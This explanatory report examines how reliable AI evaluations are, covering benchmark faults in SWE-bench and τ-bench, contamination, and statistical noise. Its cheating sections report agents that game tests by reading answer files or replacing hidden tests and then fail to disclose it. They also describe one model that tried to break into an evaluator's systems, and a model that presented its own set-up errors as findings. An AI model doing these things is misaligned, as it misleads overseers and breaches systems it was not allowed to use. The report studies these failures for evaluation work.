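The figures also describe an old model. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, estimates a time horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against one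 explanation of the 2025 gap, that models improve only at work a program can mark. But the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it may not apply to a team whose work has none.

### Judging AI by the standard for employees

Another approach is to give a model real work and judge it as an employer would. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried this with tasks from its own jobs. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as the models improve.

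In October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on the lists that Epoch's staff used for marking. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. A report can meet many of the listed requirements and still be worse than no report. In one task, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return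 an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. But two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, so the verdict depends partly on the standard an employer applies.

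In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work, where Astra averaged 65%. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so the index would not have helped anyone at Epoch choose between them.

This result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is the better model for everyone. Epoch's staff both wrote and marked the tasks, and there are only 11, so the average moves by nine points if one task goes from complete failure to full marks. Other tests of real work produce different rankings. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, and placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall despite its poor results in software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software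 engineering* reports a similar split in the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the part that covers software engineering.

Epoch also removed a basic chart task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work, so people believed this result and used it. But if a team removes tasks as models master them, the average score increasingly reflects the work that AI still can't do. It doesn't measure the share of Epoch's whole workload that a model can handle.

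The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing marking also makes a large difference. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, counts a project only if human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out and 15.8% by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of a set of 91 tasks. The stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. Partial credit is reasonable for someone who wants a first draft and will check it carefully. The shop's customers don't check drafts, so the shop should count a refund as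 correct only if every part of it is correct.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that solves a problem in one test may fail on the same problem in the next. Suppose that two versions of the shop's assistant each handle 90 of 100 refund requests correctly on a single run. The first version fails on the same ten requests every time. The second has a one in ten chance of failing on any request, so over five runs it handles only about 59 of the 100 requests correctly every time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The two versions get the same score on a single run but need different repairs. The team can look for what the first version's ten failures have in common, while the second version could fail on any customer's request.

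Wording can matter too. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam for people is unlikely to ask the same question in several phrasings, but language models are sensitive to minor variations in a prompt. They recommend adding such variations to a benchmark, and suggest rewording the questions in GSM8K. At the shop, a customer who types a refund request in a hurry should get the same decision as one who writes a formal complaint.

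Sometimes a single success is the right thing to measure. Bean and colleagues mention a study by Phuong and others in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely produced. Those rare successes matter to someone who wants to know whether a model could ever help with a dangerous task. The shop, however, needs consistent success, so it should run each refund request several times and in several wordings, and look at the worst results as well as the average.

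### Drawing tests from real use

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to draw its cases from real use. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, in which a team divides cases into types and draws some from each. Only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling. The shop could sort last month's requests by type, draw conversations at random within each type, and include the chats that customers abandoned. Rare but expensive cases, such as large refunds, should make up a larger share of the test than of real requests. The team can then weight each type by its real frequency when calculating the overall pass rate, which would have exposed the drop in the table above.

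Reading real conversations also helps a team decide what to measure. Husain contrasts starting from standard qualities such as "toxicity" (top-down) with writing notes on whatever went wrong and then grouping them (bottom-up). At Nurture Boss, the company with the apartment-rental assistant, three problems made up over 60% of the faults found bottom-up: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling. A ready-made helpfulness score would probably not have revealed any of them.

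A new product has no conversations to read. For that case Husain suggests a grid with three dimensions: the features of the product, the scenarios it may meet, and the types of people who use it. For an assistant for estate agents at a company called Rechat, he listed four of each. Features included property search and scheduling, scenarios included "no matches" and "multiple matches", and the types of user included investors and first-time buyers. The full grid has 64 combinations, and a language model can write a realistic request for each. For the online shop, a few combinations might look like this:

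| Feature | Scenario | Customer | Test message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Two open orders | In a hurry | "cancel my order pls" |
| Refund | Ten days past the deadline | Angry regular | "I've spent hundreds with you and you won't take back one lamp?" |
| Order lookup | No such order | Misreads the order number | "Where is parcel 40718? It should have come Monday" |

Husain would have the language model write only the customer's side. If it also wrote the ideal replies, its own mistakes would become the standard for the test. The cases should use real constraints, such as the shop's refund deadline. Someone has to check that each case creates the situation it is meant to test. For example, the customer in a hurry needs two open orders in the test database, or the assistant will cancel the only order it finds and pass without facing any difficulty.

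Husain reports that this method has worked at dozens of companies, but he doesn't compare them with teams that didn't use it. Its main weakness is that a grid lists what could happen but not how often. The team also chose the rows and columns, so a problem nobody imagined won't be in the grid. Once real customers arrive, the shop should add their conversations and use them to estimate how common each combination is.

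### What generic benchmarks are still good for

A small company can't run its own tests on every model, but it can easily look up general benchmarks. These can help it compare models even when the scores mean little by themselves. A model that scores 80% on a set of office tasks may not be able to do 80% of anyone's office work, but if it beats another model by 30 points on several such sets, it is probably the better choice for most offices.

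Progress on these benchmarks is also some evidence of real usefulness. In a February 2026 report for Epoch AI, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham examined benchmarks meant to represent economically valuable work. They expected progress on them to correlate with economic usefulness, but found the tasks too self-contained to indicate that AI could take over whole jobs. METR similarly suggests that the trend in a measurement may be more useful than any single value.

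This reply is convincing for large differences but much less so for small ones, such as the near-tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is also more convincing when the benchmark is close to the intended use. A company that builds a coding assistant would have learned more from the software engineering part of Epoch's index than from the overall figure, which put the other model first. The shop could use benchmarks and prices to cut twenty models to three in an afternoon, then test those three on its own 200 conversations.

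## How often are the tests themselves wrong?

A team that uses benchmarks to cut twenty models to three is relying on other people to have written fair tasks and correct answers, and often they haven't. OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks and found faults in at least one in six problems in SWE-bench Verified and roughly three in ten in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. Some faults lower a model's score and others raise it, so a reader can't correct a score by adding a few points.

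### How OpenAI chose 500 problems

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. A grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set passes both before and after a good repair, and catches changes that break something else.

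Much of the trouble arises because the projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own repair. In a problem from the scikit-learn library, a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. After some discussion, the developers decided to retire the setting and display a warning. The test requires that warning word for word, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed problems from the SWE-bench coding benchmark. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 problems. Three of them rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if even one reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged another major fault. That removed 68.3% of the problems and left about 540. OpenAI then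 selected 500 of these, keeping as many of the hardest as it could and choosing the rest at random.

The 68.3% probably overstates how many of the original problems were broken, since one strict reviewer could remove a problem that two others thought fair. OpenAI accepted this to be more confident in the problems it kept. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set was somewhat easier, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests the reviewers removed impossible problems as well as hard ones.

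### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

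This figure covers only the 138 audited problems, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI picked them because a model had trouble with them, so they were more likely than the rest to be faulty. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a lower bound, because nobody audited the other 362. Few of those can have tests that reject every correct solution, since o3 kept passing them. But they may well have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would miss. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair.

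The same 82 problems make up a larger share of failures as models improve. If GPT-4o, which scored 33.2%, failed all of them, they would account for about a quarter of its 334 failures. If a model that scored 80.9% failed all of them, 82 of its roughly 95 failures would be caused by errors in the benchmark. A benchmark can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one and still be useless for comparing two strong ones.

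### Models that had seen the answers

Strong models still solve some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later release notes. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over those six months.

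This is contamination, which OpenAI had warned of in 2024 because the problems and their solutions are public. To look for it more widely, the company gave GPT-5 each problem's description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to try to elicit memorized details from three other models. All three reproduced details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced parts of the description and the exact code change.

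A questioner that has the answer can give it away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such hints. The company published examples but didn't report how many problems each model had memorized. The experiment is good evidence that the benchmark had leaked into training data at several companies. It doesn't show how much this raised anyone's score, or whether it helped one company more than another.

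OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, until better tests were ready. The same experiment had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but it was rarer, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word.

### The replacement had faults too

Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited this benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

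OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They did this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

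These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, although the two reviews left out the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. They can't be used to show that SWE-Bench Pro is worse than SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI screened every task in Pro but only the troublesome ones in Verified. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

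The fault count also casts doubt on the 80.3% score. The model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 if the engineers are right. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized it from training.

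OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It advised developers to examine results on SWE-Bench Pro carefully and asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models. It reasoned that bug reports and tests in public projects are by-products of long discussions between people who could ask each other what a vague sentence meant, while a model has to work from the sentence alone.

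### Six kinds of fault

The same faults turn up well beyond these two benchmarks. Most belong to one of six kinds.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct answers | In a problem from the code checker Pylint, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions | Too low |
| Tests accept wrong answers | KernelBench checks code for graphics chips with new numbers but never with new array shapes, so some faulty code passes | Too high |
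| The task is underspecified | In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug and the tests cover three | Too low |
| The environment is broken | Websites changed after the release of OSWorld, a test of computer use, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks | Too low |
| Answers leak | In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude could read the file history left over from earlier attempts | Too high |
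| The agent can cheat | In SWE-Lancer, an agent can replace the hidden tests with one that always passes | Too high |

A problem can have more than one kind of fault. The scikit-learn problem, for instance, had a vague description and a test that was too strict.

Zhu and colleagues found that lenient tests in KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points, and that the changed websites lowered one agent's score on OSWorld's browser tasks by 28 points. Other figures describe only what an agent could gain, which may be far more than real agents do. For example, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving anything, but that doesn't mean that any published score is false.

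The τ-bench result is the most relevant to the shop, because that benchmark tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. The shop's tests would have the same flaw if the grader checked only that no refund went out, because a crashed assistant would pass every conversation in which the right answer was to refuse.

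A faulty task that no model can pass lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. A fault that affects models differently is worse for a team choosing between them. Anthropic describes METR tasks that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

### How often models cheat

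A loophole matters only if a model uses it, and current models vary widely in how often they do. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often agents running on 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) give more of the tracker's cheating rates.

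| Model | Average share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rates are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among models with similar rates is uncertain, but uncertainty of that size can't account for the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. Its definition of cheating is broad enough to include a scenario in which an agent that had to free disk space deleted a file another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it isn't faking a test result, so a cheating rate of 4% doesn't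 mean that 4% of a model's benchmark score is false.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating inflated scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. Twenty-two models attempted 23 tasks, and the researchers checked every transcript. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when they counted only passes without cheating. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. The lower figure may understate what the models can do, since a model that looked up an answer might have found it unaided. Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST, for example, found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a similar benchmark.

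Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tests by cheating, and four cheated more after at least one of the warnings. When web searches were forbidden, cheating shifted towards probing the test system.

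Evaluators have to check for cheating themselves, because models don't reliably report it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined had attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. When the institute asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models also cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

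In one of the institute's cases, staff had set up a task incorrectly, so no model could solve it. One model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, setting off a security alert. An impossible task can therefore lead a persistent agent to break the rules, as well as lower its score, because no permitted approach will work.

### CORE-Bench: 42%, 78%, 95%

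Bad grading may be only part of the reason a corrected score is far higher than the original. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% because of both corrected faults and a less restrictive scaffold, or agent program. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates the two effects. The benchmark's creators first ran the model in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, where it scored 42%. It scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran it in the company's Claude Code, and corrected grading then raised the score to 95%.

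Of the 53 points, 36 came from the different agent program and 17 from better grading. The split depends somewhat on the order of the changes. With the old agent program, the model would probably have produced fewer good answers for the grader to wrongly reject, so improving the grading first would have added less than 17 points.

The grading faults were subtle. The creators had worked through each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within the range that those three results predicted. For some tasks all three results were identical, so the range had no width and the grader failed answers that differed only in a distant decimal place. The wording of other tasks allowed more than one reasonable interpretation. The creators checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. They removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer on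 the web.

The change of scaffold is harder to call a correction. The creators had used one scaffold for every model to compare them fairly. Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47%, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in it than in CORE-Agent. Apart from the grading faults, 42% was an accurate score for Opus 4.5 in a scaffold that didn't suit it. A team that builds its own agent software most needs to know how a model performs in that software, which neither published score measures.

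Nobody noticed the grading faults at first because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark came out. A grader that is too strict about decimals doesn't affect the score when the answers are plainly wrong. The creators concluded that automatic grading works well up to a score of about 80%, and that people need to check the rest of a benchmark by hand.

### Finding the faults

A team can catch many faults before any model attempts a task. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution (a known good answer) for each task and running it through the graders. If it fails, either the task or the grader is broken. For the shop, a support agent would handle each of the 200 conversations correctly, and the grader should pass all 200. The team should also submit an empty reply to every conversation, which would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. Two people who know the subject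 should be able to judge an attempt separately and reach the same verdict.

A reference solution doesn't prove that the grader will accept other good answers. The original SWE-bench problems all came with a working repair that passed the tests, yet reviewers rejected more than two-thirds of the problems. The next step is to run several models many times and look for odd results. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. Surprising successes can also point to a broken task. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents could reach the target server directly, without attacking anything. After the researchers closed that route, success rates fell by 10 percentage points.

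Someone has to read the transcripts to find out why a model failed a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that a failure may be due to a refusal or a software bug instead of a lack of skill, and that a pass rate doesn't show which. The institute studied 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noted anything strange. They then measured the length, message types and tool use of all the transcripts. Finally, they searched for telling phrases and had a language model label messages from a smaller sample.

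In about 30% of one model's transcripts, each around 800 messages long, nearly all of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It kept entering these refusals into the tool meant for submitting answers, which it used some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate had counted the refusals as failures to solve the task, so the institute could not tell whether the model had the skill. Other models gave up, and one said so in a message.

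The institute admits that its reading followed no strict protocol. Its staff also began with failed attempts, which is natural when people worry that a score is too low. But a team that corrects only unfair failures can only raise its score. Suppose the shop's team reads all 26 failed conversations and finds eight that the grader should have passed. Correcting those eight raises the score from 87% to 91%. If the team also reads 40 of the 174 passes and finds two that should have failed, it can expect about nine such mistakes among all the passes. The corrected score is about 86.5%, slightly below the original 87%.

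Reading enough passing runs to catch cheating takes a lot of time. For its cheating study, the UK AI Security Institute used a language model to search the transcripts and compared its findings with examples people had identified. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes known kinds of cheating easy to count, but an agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted may still escape notice.

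Zhu and colleagues combine most of these checks in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. This includes clearing out old files between attempts and keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them. Another part covers whether the grader passes an attempt only when it has really succeeded, and a third covers what the benchmark's creators disclose. The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten fell short in their reporting. The researchers chose these benchmarks partly for their popularity, so the counts may not hold for tests in general. A private test that nobody outside the team has examined could easily be worse.

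The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which had given credit for one type of database attack whenever the command "SLEEP" appeared in a log, even if the database had never run it. Zhu and colleagues report that fixing the faults they found reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Once a team repairs a test, the old and new scores are no longer comparable. The CORE-Bench paper describes this as a general difficulty for benchmarks that keep changing. The problem is easier for the shop, which can regrade its stored transcripts whenever it corrects a marking rule. If it changes a conversation or the test system, it has to rerun the old prompt as well as running the new one. Otherwise the team may credit the new prompt with an improvement that came from the repair.

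## How large must a difference be before a team should act on it?

Even if the tests are flawless, chance alone can easily lift the pass rate on 200 conversations from 84% to 87%. The shop's team may still be right to adopt the new prompt, because the decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The margin of error on three points

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard experimental statistics to language-model evaluations, which most developers were reporting without any margin of error. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The shop wants to know the pass rate over all the conversations its customers might have, and a different 200 conversations would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure typically varies from one sample to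 another. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result is a 95% interval, which means that, in the long run, about 95% of ranges calculated this way contain the true value.

| Quantity | Standard error | Result for the shop, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of one version | √(p(1 − p)/n) | Old prompt 84% ± 5.1, new prompt 87% ± 4.7 |
| Difference, unpaired | √(SE_old² + SE_new²) | 3 points ± 6.9 |
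| Difference, paired | √(g + f − (g − f)²/n) / n | 3 points ± 4.6 |

Here p is the pass rate, n is the number of conversations, g is the number that newly pass, and f is the number that newly fail.

The unpaired formula suits comparisons in which each version was tested on different conversations. The shop ran both prompts on the same 200, so it can compare them one conversation at a time. Suppose both prompts passed 160 conversations and both failed 18, while 14 newly pass and 8 newly fail. Only those last 22 help show which prompt is better. Pairing narrows the interval without requiring more conversations, but it still runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 7.6. A fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time.

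Miller also gives a formula for the number of conversations needed: n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d², where d is the difference the team wants to detect and v is the variance of the change per conversation, 0.109 for the shop. The 1.96 keeps false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of size d. To detect three points, the shop needs roughly 950 paired conversations, or about 2,150 per version if it doesn't pair them. With 200 paired conversations, it would detect a real three-point improvement only about one time in four.

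Few small companies have 950 good test conversations. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, which makes sense because early changes tend to have large effects. If a new prompt fixes 18 conversations out of 50 and breaks three, the gain is 30 points, plus or minus 16. To detect a difference half as large, a team needs four times as many conversations.

On small test sets, the usual formula also understates the margin of error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known pass rates and found that 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If the assistant passes all 20 of the shop's refund tests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

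### Running the same test again

Some of the variation in scores arises because a model's answers differ between runs. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in business software, the same model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. In one pair of runs, the model's written reasoning matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the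 model looked in a single file and put the repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

Both of those runs used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each token, so a model set to zero should in theory repeat itself exactly. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware can make runs diverge. Lowering the temperature can also change what the team is measuring. One model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when its temperature was lowered. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature just to get steadier scores.

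A better remedy is to run each question several times and average the results. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference a team can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs help little because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources prediction noise and data noise, and measures both across many pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging helps most when a team also pairs its comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs can separate two typical models only if they differ by at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb for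 single runs is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's pass rate. The shop's figures fit this rule (2.3 points against 2.4 to 2.6). But Wang tested only evaluations that mark answers right or wrong, so the rule may fail for a judge that gives marks out of ten.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that nine runs of each agent would typically be enough to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 runs a one-point improvement. These estimates account only for prediction noise on the same 500 problems. If the shop reran its tests often enough, it could become certain that the new prompt does better on its stored conversations, but the prompt still might not do better with its customers.

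### Conversations that succeed or fail together

All of these formulas require the conversations to be independent of one another. Testing a request in several wordings is good practice, but it breaks that condition, because an assistant that mishandles one wording of a late refund request will probably mishandle the others. Miller recalculated the standard error of real results on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that it tripled after allowing for the shared passages. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%, so a team has to calculate the effect for its own data.

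Suppose the shop's 200 conversations are 40 situations, each worded five ways, and the new prompt's effects on any two wordings of the same situation have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7, which widens the interval from 3 ± 4.6 to 3 ± 7.9. The 200 conversations then give only about as much information as 67 independent ones. The team can avoid understating the uncertainty by averaging over the five wordings and counting each situation once.

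### Choosing the best of many versions

A false-positive rate of 5% applies to a single comparison. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Four models make six pairs, and in 19% of the simulations at least one pair appeared to differ. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which reduced the 19% to 4%. In real results from six models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed at the uncorrected 5% threshold, but only three did after the correction.

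Picking the highest score causes a related problem called the winner's curse, because that score is likely to be high partly by luck. Suppose the shop's engineer writes ten prompts that all have a true pass rate of 84%. If chance affects each score separately, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. An engineer who reports only that prompt will appear to have gained four points.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that this effect inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The researchers placed 13 of the 173 entries in a leading group whose order the benchmark can't determine. A shop with ten prompts can avoid this inflation by choosing the best prompt on half of its conversations and measuring it on the other half.

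### When the computers differ

These margins account only for random variation. A difference in the computers that run a test can raise or lower all the scores together, and testing more conversations won't remove that error.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks such as training a model or building software. The benchmark comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit, and the score rose by 6 points.

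Raising resources to three times the recommended amounts mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% without a clear change in the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The test had become easier because agents could succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

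Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the test set-ups are documented and match. Its staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the company's servers, but they didn't measure this.

Technical problems can also change which questions a score covers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

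At the shop, a slow order system could make cancellations fail with either prompt. If the team tested the old prompt last month and the new one today, it can't tell whether a better result came from the new prompt or from a faster order system. The team should test both prompts on the same day, alternating between them.

### Why people ignore noisy alarms

Many teams run a check on every change and raise an alarm if the score falls. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are harmful. The check catches 8 of them, but it also flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of the 26 alarms (31%) are for harmful changes.

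Ignoring such alarms can be rational. If 18 alarms are false and 8 are real, 31% of alarms are real. If catching a harmful change saves ten hours of later trouble, investigating an alarm then saves 3.1 hours on average, but it takes an engineer four hours. If the team cuts the false alarms to 4.5 and still catches 8 harmful changes, 64% of alarms are real, and an investigation saves 6.4 hours on average, more than the four it takes. Developers who dismiss flaky tests may be making much the same calculation informally.

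Cutting false alarms has a price, though. The table assumes that every harmful change lowers the true pass rate by the same amount.

| Check, per 100 changes | Harmful changes caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Larger fall needed for an alarm, same conversations | about 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Larger sample, about 2.2 times as many conversations | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
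| Original check, with each alarm confirmed on a fresh set | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |

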